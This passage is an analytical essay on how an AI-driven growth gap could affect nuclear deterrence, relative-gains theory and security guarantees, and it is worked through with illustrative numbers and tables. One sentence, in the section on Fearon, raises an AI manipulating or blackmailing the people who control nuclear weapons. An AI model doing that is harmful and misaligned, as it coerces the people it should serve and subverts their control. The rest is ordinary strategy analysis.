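| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted in flight | Warheads that arrive | Arsenal needed for ten to arrive |
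|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100 | 20 |
| 80% | 20% | 32 | 63 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 200 |
| 95% | 80% | 2 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 10,000 |

Neither the first strike nor missile defence has to be perfect, because their effects multiply. In the fourth row, the first strike alone would leave ten warheads and interception alone would leave forty, but together they would leave two. For this reason, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that truly effective missile defence could make a first strike safe even if the strike missed some weapons.

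Actual results could differ widely from these averages. If the 200 warheads are on four submarines and the rival has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, it destroys all four about 81 per cent of the time and no warheads land. In the other 19 per cent of cases, at least one submarine escapes and ten or more warheads land despite 80 per cent interception. A leader considering war has to think about that one-in-five chance rather than the average of two warheads landing. Real submarines would also share weaknesses, so a method that finds one would probably find the others.

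### What one more warhead costs

The side that can add another weapon more cheaply has an advantage in a long competition. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a weapon divided by what the other side spent on it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten to one against the defence.

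If both states devote the same share of GDP to this contest, the richer one can overcome the unfavourable cost ratio and match every new missile once its economy is ten times as large. With growth of 10 per cent against 2, as in the earlier example, its economy is only 4.5 times as large after twenty years. With growth of 30 per cent against 3, it is ten times as large after ten years. An ordinary growth gap therefore doesn't let the richer state afford a shield against nuclear missiles, but an explosive one might.

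AI could also improve the ratio itself. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s it could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, and he imagines an interceptor for $100,000. That price would require a hundredfold fall, because a tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. His evidence supports less than a tenfold fall. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending, so making both free would cut total costs by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production. The missile's owner could also add decoys. If each missile released nine decoys that the defence couldn't tell from the warhead, stopping it would take ten interceptors, which would cost $1 million even at $100,000 each.

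Current plans show how large the attacker's advantage is. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. That is $175 billion a year, more than five times North Korea's annual output if the thousand-to-one comparison is right.

### The case that AI will break deterrence

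Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence would probably let a country destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays, he expects better sensors to locate submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage weapons on the ground. He also thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes similar routes to a "strategic monopoly" on power.

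AI seems more likely to help an attacker find mobile missile launchers than submarines. Winter-Levy calls finding launchers close to a proven use of AI, because states already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. AI could shrink the area that an attacker has to search and bomb. The data on submarines are much poorer, because water blocks radar, sound becomes distorted over long distances, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another.

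An attacker could instead target command systems, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to the forces. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on these networks the most plausible way for AI to matter, and also the hardest to assess. Even delaying a launch order might give the attacker time to hunt for launchers.

Aschenbrenner's historical examples don't support much of this. He cites the Gulf War, in which a coalition twenty or thirty years ahead in technology lost 292 people while destroying most of Iraq's army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. He also cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, where defences reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. More than half were slow drones, and if every one of the missiles and drones had carried a nuclear warhead, the 1 per cent that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions. His argument depends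 on the forecast that AI will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

### Why Fearon expects deterrence to hold

Fearon argues that AI could undo the nuclear revolution only by providing a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks both are unlikely even with superintelligence, which he includes in "AGI". A disarming strike needs thousands of steps to go right at once. If each of 1,000 independent steps worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work in only 37 per cent of attempts. Backups would improve those odds, but nobody could test the whole plan.

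*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula that shows how much this uncertainty matters:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

V* is the smallest gain that would make a first strike worthwhile, I is the cost of attacking, π is the chance of disarming the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of disarming the enemy would need a gain of 102, which is more than the damage it risks. The required gain falls to about 12 if the chance is 90 per cent, and to about 2 if it is 99 per cent.

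Suppose that advisers promise a 99 per cent chance of success, but the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that their model is worthless and the true odds are even. The overall chance of success falls to 89 per cent, and the required gain rises from 2 to 13. The paper uses the formula only as a contrast, since it assumes that a state with AGI would face no credible second strike, which Fearon disputes.

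Besides using decoys and disconnected networks, a state without AGI could, in Fearon's view, keep more bombers in the air or base submarines in large inland lakes. A missile shield wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing *Poseidon*, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defence. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

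AI could also help with hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

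Fearon's argument about testing is weaker for tracking nuclear forces than for destroying them. A navy can follow real submarines for months without attacking them and learn how often it loses track of them. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well from the 1960s to the 1980s, although never well enough for a disarming strike. Fearon also has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he suspects nuclear deterrence would then be among the smaller problems.

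Strategists also disagree about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Many academics think that even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal would make victory meaningless if it survived a first strike. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI could give a rival a useful advantage well before it enabled that rival to disarm anyone completely.

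### When the attacker moves first

Countermeasures work only if they arrive in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states generally take a very long time to modify strategic weapons, perhaps too long if AI speeds up an adversary's research. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could create windows of vulnerability, when one state can find another's weapons and the other hasn't yet adapted. Other states would see a missile shield or a large network of ocean sensors being built, but they might not notice better software for analysing existing data. A state that has given up frontier AI would find such software especially hard to notice, because it has no comparable system to test how well its own weapons are hidden.

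Even during such a window, a leader would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a calculation. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it against the Soviet Union. Similar warnings have also been made for years. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, two leading scholars announced in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending and repeated the claim seventeen years later. No nuclear state attempted a disarming strike between the two claims.

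The remedies are also dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect frightened governments to let more people order a launch, or to build automatic systems like Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) presents the arguments that automation makes retaliation more certain after an attack on command systems and that it makes a mistaken launch more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A growth gap could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it didn't make conquest easier.

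### With its own weapons, under an umbrella, or with neither

A state with its own nuclear weapons, such as Britain, France or India, has the least to fear from a rival's growth. It can deter the rival by ensuring that enough of its warheads would survive an attack, which costs far less than matching the rival's army and often needs no advanced technology. The danger is greatest for a small arsenal that relies on one type of launcher. Britain can launch its warheads only from its four submarines, usually with one on patrol, so one breakthrough in tracking submarines could threaten its entire deterrent. Russia and China also have missiles on trucks, which a rival would have to find by other means.

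States such as Japan, South Korea and Germany rely on a protector's nuclear umbrella. The umbrella is less robust than a national deterrent because the protector must risk its own cities to defend an ally (the "Los Angeles for Tallinn" problem). In Fearon's auction, the ally's bid depends on the protector's willingness to take that risk. The protector may have better weapons than the rival but care less about the outcome.

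Suppose retaliation would do 100 units of damage to the rival and conquest would gain it 10. If the victim has its own nuclear weapons and a 90 per cent chance of using them, the rival expects to lose 90. If the victim relies on a protector with a 20 per cent chance of responding, the rival expects to lose 20, which is still enough to deter it. Now suppose better missile defence halves the damage to the rival, and the greater danger makes the protector half as likely to respond. The expected losses fall to 45 and 5, so the rival is still deterred from attacking a state with its own weapons but not one that relies on a protector.

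Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten American survival. The invasion is weak evidence about formal allies, since the United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine. But Goldstein and Salib also argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but not police the rest of the world. That should worry allies, because protecting them is part of what the United States could no longer do.

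The outlook for a state that relies on another country's nuclear weapons is better if that protector keeps frontier AI. Supporters of damage limitation argue that a country's threats are more believable when it can limit the harm to its own cities. If they are right, missile defence would strengthen the guarantee if the protector had it and weaken the guarantee if the rival did. For the protected state, the technological balance between its protector and the rival probably matters more than its own lack of frontier AI.

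Nuclear deterrence does not protect a state that has neither its own nuclear weapons nor a place under an ally's nuclear umbrella. Such a state depends on conventional forces, its own and perhaps a protector's, so its rival's growth has the full effect described earlier. It also has the strongest reason to build nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that a small, well-hidden arsenal makes the size of an enemy's economy largely irrelevant to invasion, such an arsenal would be the cheapest answer to a growth gap. An agreement to limit frontier AI could then encourage the spread of nuclear weapons unless it came with a nuclear umbrella. The rival might also attack before the new weapons were ready.

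### Threats that nuclear weapons don't stop

Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a small island. In 1982 Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power. Britain retook them with conventional forces. A much richer rival could seize similar territory and defend it too well for conventional forces to retake it. Fearon accepts that the first armies to use AI well might seize marginal territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers must expose themselves to cross open ground. But after a quick seizure, the victim would have to attack to recover its territory, so the defender's advantage would go to the side that seized it.

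A blockade forces the victim to choose between giving in and firing first. In 1948, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. The Americans and British broke the blockade with money and aircraft rather than nuclear threats, flying in food and coal for almost a year. A richer rival can keep its ships at sea longer, and an island state that imports most of its fuel would soon need a protector willing to escort tankers.

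Cyberattacks are easier to deny, and a government would be very unlikely to answer a power cut with a nuclear strike. Fearon thinks that if both sides can get into each other's military systems, both may lose confidence in their plans and become more cautious. If only one side can do so, this could greatly help it in a conventional attack, at least for a while. A forgoing state would be vulnerable to such an attack unless it could use its protector's AI for defence.

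Pressure such as sanctions and cyber operations has rarely made a nuclear-armed state give way on something vital. Winter-Levy calls the record of these tools against such states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". But a rival can make gains gradually, taking an island one year and closing a shipping route the next, and no single loss may ever seem worth a nuclear war.

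## When relative gains should matter to a state that is growing richer

In the earlier example of two equal economies growing at 2 and 5 per cent a year, the state that forgoes faster growth is about 50 per cent richer after twenty years, but its output is only 56 per cent of its rival's. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether a relative loss like this justifies turning down a deal that leaves both sides better off.

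### Waltz's worry and Grieco's formula

Kenneth Waltz set out the standard argument for worrying about relative gains in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). When two states could both gain by cooperating, he wrote, an insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?" If they split the gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Waltz thought uncertainty about each other's future intentions was enough to deter both states from cooperating, even if neither currently meant harm.

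Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, turned the worry into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

The value a state puts on a deal is U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If V is 2 and W is 10, then U = 2 − 8k, so the state accepts the deal only if k is below 0.25. The break-even value of k is V / (W − V), which falls as the partner's gain grows.

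Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between friends. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that all of them fear falling behind, though only some want to come out on top. (The formula is slightly too simple for this, because a state that gains more than its partner counts the difference as a bonus.)

He expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an old ally, and higher when a partner can easily turn its gains into power. It should be lowest in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a security community, whose members are confident they will settle their disputes without fighting. Deutsch's examples were the United States with Canada, and Norway with Sweden. Open University's *China and the USA* notes that many realists accept this variation and expect states to worry about relative gains mainly when they face a powerful and hostile rival.

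A state can make a simple estimate of k by multiplying the harm a richer partner could do by the chance that it would do it. Suppose each unit of the gap would let the partner take half a unit from the state by force. If the chance that it would try is 10 per cent, k is 0.05 and the state should accept the deal in the example. At 60 per cent, k is 0.3 and it should refuse. The estimate has to cover the whole life of the deal, so a government that trusts its partner today still has to guess who will run that country in twenty years.

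The size of the economic gap alone is a poor guide to danger. Estonia worries about invasion and New Zealand does not, even though the American economy is more than a hundred times the size of New Zealand's and the Russian economy is only about fifty times the size of Estonia's.

### What a refusal would change

In Grieco's formula, if a state refuses a deal, neither it nor its partner gains anything. This suits a trade agreement between two countries but fits the AI bargain badly, because the rival will keep building frontier AI whether or not the other state forgoes it.

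Suppose the rival gains 10 in either case. The forgoing state gains 2 if it accepts the bargain and 3 if it refuses and builds its own AI. Accepting is then worth 2 − 8k and refusing is worth 3 − 7k, so the cost of accepting is 1 + k before counting the guarantee. A state with a k of 0.25 should accept if it values the guarantee at more than 1.25, and a state with a k of 1 should accept if it values the guarantee at more than 2. The rival's gain has dropped out of the comparison. More generally:

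cost of accepting = (1 + k) × (own gain if it refuses − own gain if it accepts)

A state that worries about its position should therefore give more weight to its own lost growth, but it has no reason to count the rival's growth as a loss from the bargain. In the IMF's high case, a state that builds frontier AI gains 5.4 per cent over ten years, and a rich state with full access gains about 4.7 per cent. With a k of 1, giving up the difference is equivalent to losing 1.4 per cent of GDP, which is a small loss in return for a promise of defence. If the state that gives up building also loses access to advanced AI, the loss rises to 10.8 per cent. The loss is zero for a state that could never have afforded to build frontier AI and that keeps the same access either way, however much it worries about its position.

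The rival's gain matters again if the bargain itself increases that gain. This could happen if the state that forgoes its own AI programme rents AI from the rival's companies, or if its programme would have taken customers from them.

### Powell's model, in which states care only about themselves

Grieco treats concern about relative gains as part of what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shows that this concern can arise between states that care only about their own welfare. In his model, two states can cooperate and then either can use force, so a state that gains more from cooperation may later use that advantage against the other.

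A simplified version with invented numbers works like this:

1. States A and B consider a deal that gives A 2 units and B 10. Without the deal, neither gains anything.
2. They then have another 10 units to divide. In peace, each gets 5.
3. If they made the deal, B is now strong enough to attack, win and take 9 of the 10 units, leaving A with 1.
4. War costs B an amount c. It attacks only if 9 − c is more than 5, which means only if c is below 4.
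5. A can work this out before it decides on the deal.

| A's total | War costs B more than 4 | War costs B less than 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the deal | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| A refuses the deal | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In both columns, A wants as much as possible for itself. When war is expensive, it accepts a deal that gives B five times as much, but when war is cheap, it refuses the same deal. An observer might wrongly conclude from the refusal that A cares about its rank.

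This is more useful to a forgoing state than a fixed k, because it shows what would make an unequal deal safe. Suppose war would cost B only 3 units, so that A would refuse the deal. A protector then promises to defend A, and B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the protector would fight, which would cost B another 10. B's expected cost of war rises to 5, and A can accept. A guarantee therefore helps determine whether relative gains matter at all, and a state that rejects one because of the growth gap may be rejecting the protection that would make the gap safe. A nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike also keeps c high, however rich B becomes.

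In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco, Powell and Snidal later debated how much such models can explain. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons for caring about relative gains. One plausible reason is that a much richer neighbour can extract concessions through trade or finance without threatening war, which might concern a forgoing state even if it were safe from invasion.

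The political scientist Steven Miller sides with Powell in a blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024). He objects that realists attribute the worry about relative gains to anarchy, which is always present, although the worry comes and goes. He is equally critical of their liberal opponents, who often rely on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to cheat although both would do better by cooperating. In his example, each player loses 5 per round if both cheat and 1 if both cooperate, so over three rounds each loses 15 or 3. But this comparison assumes that both players survive to the third round, and the promise of future cooperation is worthless if one side can eliminate the other after the first.

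Miller goes further and argues that in a bargain over anything worth fighting for, all gains are relative, because more for one side means less for the other. This is true of an island or a stretch of border, but not of national income, since two economies can both grow. The forgoing state's extra income is real even if its rival's is larger, and it becomes a relative loss in Miller's sense only when the two states come to divide something they both want.

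Keohane and Martin (1995) defend the liberal side and call the relative gains question "muddled". They argue that international institutions can supply information and make commitments more credible. Miller agrees but thinks they don't explain this enough. In the AI bargain, for example, inspectors could tell the forgoing state how much of its rival's growth is going into weapons, so that it doesn't have to assume the worst.

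### More than two states

Waltz's two-to-one split is most alarming in a world of only two states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains obstruct cooperation in such a world but matter much less when there are more states, because two states that make a deal both gain relative to the states outside it.

Grieco's formula can show this if the state compares itself with the average of all other states instead of with its partner alone. For example, the partner might gain 10, the state 2, and the outsiders nothing.

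| Number of states | Average gain of the others | Value of the deal | The state refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 − 8k | k is above 0.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 − 3k | k is above 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | never |
| 11 | 1 | 2 + k | never |

With eleven states, a government that cares about its position has another reason to accept, because refusing would leave it level with nine outsiders it could have overtaken.

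Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with another proof, which he said didn't depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, later argued that the usual analysis of how the number of states affects relative gains concerns still relied on two inaccurate assumptions.

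The average is a strange measure of danger, because Poland doesn't feel safer from Russia when Portugal has a bad year. If the state in the table directs 90 per cent of its worry at its partner and spreads the rest over the outsiders, the break-even k is 0.29 however many outsiders there are, which is close to its original value. Snidal's result matters for a state with several possible enemies of similar size, but much less for one with a single obvious enemy next door.

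Frontier AI also has very few leaders. Snidal allowed that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a small number of states are the most central, as the United States and China are in AI. He also found that relative gains matter much less when the two sides were not already facing a prisoner's dilemma. That is more encouraging for the bargain, because an ally that pays for access to a protector's AI has less to gain from cheating than two rivals that promise each other to stop building it.

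### Gains that go to an ally

Joanne Gowa's 1989 article *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade* adds alliances to the analysis of relative gains. Trade makes both partners richer and frees people and money that either can move into its armed forces. Trading with an ally therefore strengthens a state's own side, whereas trading with an enemy also strengthens the enemy.

In Grieco's formula this amounts to a negative k. With a k of −0.1, a deal that gives the state 2 and its ally 10 is worth 2.8 to the state, more than its own gain. Grieco would reject a negative k, because an ally may later become an enemy. Gowa expected alliances to last longer in a world with two great powers, where a small state has few other allies to choose from, so its ally's gains are less risky for it there.

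The next table applies her point to the three parties. The forgoing state, the protector, the rival and a state outside the quarrel all start with equal economies. The fast growers grow at 5 per cent a year and the others at 2 per cent, except in the case of the hundredfold gap, where the rates are 30 and 3 per cent. Each entry is the combined output of the forgoing state and its protector divided by the rival's output after twenty years. The ratio starts at 2.

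| Who grows fast | Gap of 3% a year | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the protector | 2.8 | 106 |
| The protector and the rival | 1.6 | 1.01 |
| Only the rival | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Only the third state | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In every row, the forgoing state falls equally far behind the fastest grower. If the fastest grower is its protector, the gap means a stronger alliance and a better defence for the state, at least while the alliance lasts. But a much richer protector may also demand more from it.

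If the protector and the rival both grow fast, the alliance loses some of its lead over the rival but remains stronger. At the hundredfold gap, the protector provides almost all of the alliance's strength, and the forgoing state adds less than 1 per cent. The objection to the bargain is strongest when only the rival grows fast, but even then a growth gap of 3 per cent a year leaves the two allies together slightly larger than the rival after twenty years.

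A third state's growth changes nothing for the forgoing state until the third state takes a side. If the third state joined the rival or sold it weapons, the forgoing state would have to add the third state's output to the rival's. When the gap is small, this is a reason to watch the third state's diplomacy more closely than its growth rate.

A rival that is still catching up or pulling ahead may also prefer to wait. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that standard bargaining models, including Powell's later work on broken promises, predict that a rising state will keep the peace so that its relative power keeps increasing. Rapid growth could then make the early years of a bargain calmer than the later ones. But they also point out that Germany and Japan attacked in the Second World War even though they were rising and weaker than their opponents.

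### What states have done

*Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) concludes that relative economic gains weren't very important in Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War or in American trade with Japan before the Second. If such gains mattered as much as Waltz feared, states should have cut off trade with rising enemies. With several great powers and shifting alliances, a state couldn't count on becoming safer by trading less. Economic conflict could also make an enemy more dangerous, as when the United States cut off most of Japan's oil in the summer of 1941 and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

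Liberman also thinks earlier studies exaggerated the effect by counting policies meant to make a country richer as policies meant to make it safer. For example, a government may protect its carmakers only for the jobs.

His cases show how states behaved, not how they should have behaved. Britain kept trading with Germany and then fought it for four years. Angus Maddison estimated that the German economy grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1870 to 1913 and the British economy by 1.9 per cent. A British minister who had worried more about that gap of 0.9 percentage points might have been right, although it isn't obvious that a trade war would have slowed Germany more than Britain.

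Mariya Grinberg's *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* shows that Britain kept trading with its enemies until October 1918, about six weeks before the armistice. Britain decided whether and when to ban a product mainly by how long the enemy would need to convert it into military capability, and domestic politics played only a small part. A state that applies the same reasoning to AI should worry much less about a rival's hospitals getting richer than about the rival building software that can attack a power grid the day it is finished.

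Liberman predicted that security fears about relative gains wouldn't hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War, but that prediction looks weaker now. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China at a cost to American companies, citing military uses among its reasons. The restrictions fit Grinberg's finding better than they fit a general fear of Chinese growth, because most other trade between the two countries continued.

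### A gap of 3 per cent and a hundredfold gap

These theories imply fairly similar policies for a small gap with a rival and very different policies for an enormous gap. The table uses the same growth rates as before, over twenty years. For a gap of 3 per cent a year, V is 49 per cent of starting GDP and W is 165 per cent. For the hundredfold gap, V is 81 per cent and W is about 18,900 per cent.

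| Theory | Gap of 3% a year | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grieco | Refuse if k is above 0.42 | Refuse if k is above 0.004 |
| Powell | Accept, unless a modest lead is enough to make war pay | Refuse, unless nuclear weapons or an ally keep war expensive |
| Snidal | Worry little if there are several comparable states | Worry, because one or two states outweigh all the others |
| Gowa | Welcome the gap if the protector leads, resist it if the rival does | The same, with far more at stake |
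| Liberman | Expect states to go on trading | No comparable case |

Grieco's threshold for the hundredfold gap is so low that almost any distrust leads to refusal. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a friend will become an enemy, and k towards that enemy would be 0.5, the average k is already 0.005. The threshold is probably too strict. The formula treats every extra unit of the gap as equally dangerous, but a rival that can already conquer a country gains little more power over it by becoming ten times richer. In Powell's model, the danger appears when using force becomes worthwhile, and further growth changes much less.

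None of this work dealt with a gap as large as the hundredfold one. Waltz's example was a gain split two to one, which is fairly close to the split of about 3.4 to one that the 3 per cent gap produces. The hundredfold gap splits the gains more than 200 to one. Grieco's evidence came from trade rules and European monetary cooperation in the 1970s, when Britain, France, Ireland and Italy feared that West Germany would gain too much from a planned monetary union. Side-payments could sometimes settle such disputes. For example, Norway became more willing to join a Nordic economic arrangement partly because Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a development bank. The debate is therefore a reasonable guide to the growth gaps that most economists forecast, but applying it to explosive growth goes far beyond its evidence.

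When the growth gap is extreme, relative gains may not be the main consideration. If a state that could have grown at 30 per cent a year accepts 3 per cent in return for a security guarantee, its annual income in year 20 will be lower by about 188 times its present GDP. It should refuse that bargain even if it trusts its neighbours completely, unless it expects to be destroyed without the guarantee.

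## What a growing gap does to a security guarantee

A promise of defence may have to hold for decades while the states around the forgoing state grow at different speeds. Unequal growth can increase the danger that state would face without protection and can also leave the protector less able or willing to help.

### Danger with and without a guarantee

Let q be the chance in any one year that the rival would attack the forgoing state if it had no guarantee, and let h be the share of that danger the guarantee removes. Then:

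danger removed = q × h

danger remaining = q × (1 − h)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | At signing | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly danger without a guarantee (q) | 1% | 4% |
| Share the guarantee removes (h) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Danger removed | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Danger remaining | 0.1% | 1.6% |

As in the earlier ten-year example, the guarantee removes more danger than it did at first, but the state is less safe. Here the remaining danger is 16 times what it was. The rival accounts for a factor of four, since q has quadrupled. The weaker guarantee accounts for the other factor of four, since it used to leave 10 per cent of the danger in place and now leaves 40 per cent.

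Even if h had stayed at 0.9, the remaining danger would have risen to 0.4 per cent. To hold it at 0.1 per cent, the guarantee would have had to remove 97.5 per cent of the danger.

The value of h depends on the protector's ability to stop an attack and on its willingness to try. Defense Priorities (2025), an American research organisation that favours military restraint, points out that a threat deters only if the adversary perceives both capability and will. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

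h = ability × willingness

If the rival sees a 95 per cent chance that the protector would fight and a 95 per cent chance that it would succeed, h is about 0.9. Lowering either figure to 63 per cent brings h down to 0.6. (As the earlier nuclear example showed, this is too gloomy about nuclear protectors.)

### Adding up twenty years

Suppose that q rises from 1 to 4 per cent and h falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in even steps over twenty years. The yearly risks that remain under the guarantee add up to 14.8 percentage points, which means a 14 per cent chance of at least one attack. If q and h had stayed at their starting values, the risks would have added up to 2.0 points, and the chance would have been 2 per cent. Without any guarantee, the rise in q would have produced a 41 per cent chance.

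A government may care less about distant years than about the next few. Economists represent this with a discount rate r, which shrinks the danger in year t before adding it to the total:

total = sum of q_t × (1 − h_t) / (1 + r)^t

| Discount rate | Total if nothing changes | Total if conditions worsen | How much worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 14.8 | 7.4 times |
| 5% | 1.2 | 7.7 | 6.2 times |
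| 15% | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 times |

Discounting makes the decline look milder because about three quarters of the undiscounted danger falls in the second decade. A rate of 15 per cent is hard to defend for a whole nation, but ministers who expect to leave office in a few years may discount the future that steeply. They would find the bargain more attractive than the people who will live under it in year 20.

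The forgoing state's growth is also a reason to discount less. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, it has about 49 per cent more to lose by the end of the period, which cancels roughly two points of the discount rate. At every rate in the table, the guarantee removes 1.7 to 2 times as much danger in total as it would have if conditions had stayed the same.

### Three ways the economies could grow

The forgoing state starts with a GDP of 1, the rival with 2 and the protector with 10. The forgoing state grows by 2 per cent a year throughout. The table shows how the three GDPs compare after twenty years.

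| Growth rates | Protector to rival | Rival to forgoing state | Protector to forgoing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Protector 10%, rival 10% | 5 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| Protector 10%, rival 2% | 23 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| Protector 4%, rival 10% | 1.6 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

If the protector and the rival both grow fast, the forgoing state could no longer defend itself, and q may well rise. But the protector keeps its fivefold lead over the rival, so it can help as much as before. In this case, calculated above, h stays at 0.9 and the remaining danger rises to 0.4 per cent.

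If only the protector grows fast, the guarantee gets stronger, as in the earlier comparison of alliances, but the rival may panic. Defense Priorities adds that deterrence works only if the adversary expects to be left alone when it behaves, a condition people tend to forget. A rival watching the protector's lead grow from 5 to 23 may doubt that it will be left alone and decide to fight while it still has a chance. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the power shifts it causes, as a cause of war.

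The protector loses capacity only when the rival outgrows it. Its lead of 1.6 in year 20 would disappear in year 29. Its military lead would shrink more slowly. With the same burden and yearly losses as in the earlier example, the protector would still have about 2.5 times the rival's forces in year 20.

A protector with allies on several continents can't send all of its forces to defend one of them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reports that allied interviewees worried about whether American forces could fight in two regions. If the protector can spare half of its forces, a lead of 2.5 to 1 becomes 1.2 to 1. The rival may have only one region to think about and can use nearly everything it has.

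A lead of five to one is also too high for some real pairs of states. The American economy is more than five times the size of Russia's, but only about 1.5 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. If the rival grew at 10 per cent a year and the protector at 4, a lead of 1.5 to one would disappear in a little over seven years.

Current evidence on AI suggests this outcome isn't the most likely one for American allies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal counts forty notable models from American developers in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Segal thinks that if AI systems learn to improve themselves, the middle powers may never catch up. That would be terrible for the forgoing state's independence, but its protector would be ahead.

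Some of the protector's new power would belong to private companies. Segal writes that in late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while Anthropic's model was supporting American operations in Iran. A protector's GDP therefore overstates the resources its military can use, at least until the government settles such disputes.

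AI may also make the military balance harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues argue that people can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and that two states might go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning. A covert cyberattack could also leave one side weaker than it knows. In the formula, h depends on what the rival believes about the protector's ability, so a protector could keep a large lead and still lose some of its power to deter because the rival hasn't noticed the lead or doesn't believe in it.

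### A smaller stake for the protector

A protector may be able to defend a state but decide that the state isn't worth defending. In two of the three growth cases, the forgoing state's economy falls from 10 per cent of the size of its protector's to about 2 per cent. Its market then matters less to the protector's exporters, and its contribution to a joint defence soon becomes negligible.

On the other hand, defending a small country takes a smaller share of a rich protector's income. Suppose the defence costs the protector 1 per cent of its GDP at first, and the cost then rises in step with the rival's economy because the protector has to match a stronger opponent.

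| Growth rates | Forgoing state's economy, as a share of the protector's | Cost of defending it, as a share of the protector's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1% |
| Protector 10%, rival 10% | 2.2% | 1% |
| Protector 10%, rival 2% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Protector 4%, rival 10% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Defence gets cheaper only if the rival does not grow. If the rival grows as fast as the protector, the burden of defence stays the same while the economic stake falls by more than three quarters. So this case, which looked harmless for the protector's ability to defend its ally, may be quite bad for its willingness to do so. It is also the closest of the three cases to the current position of the United States and China.

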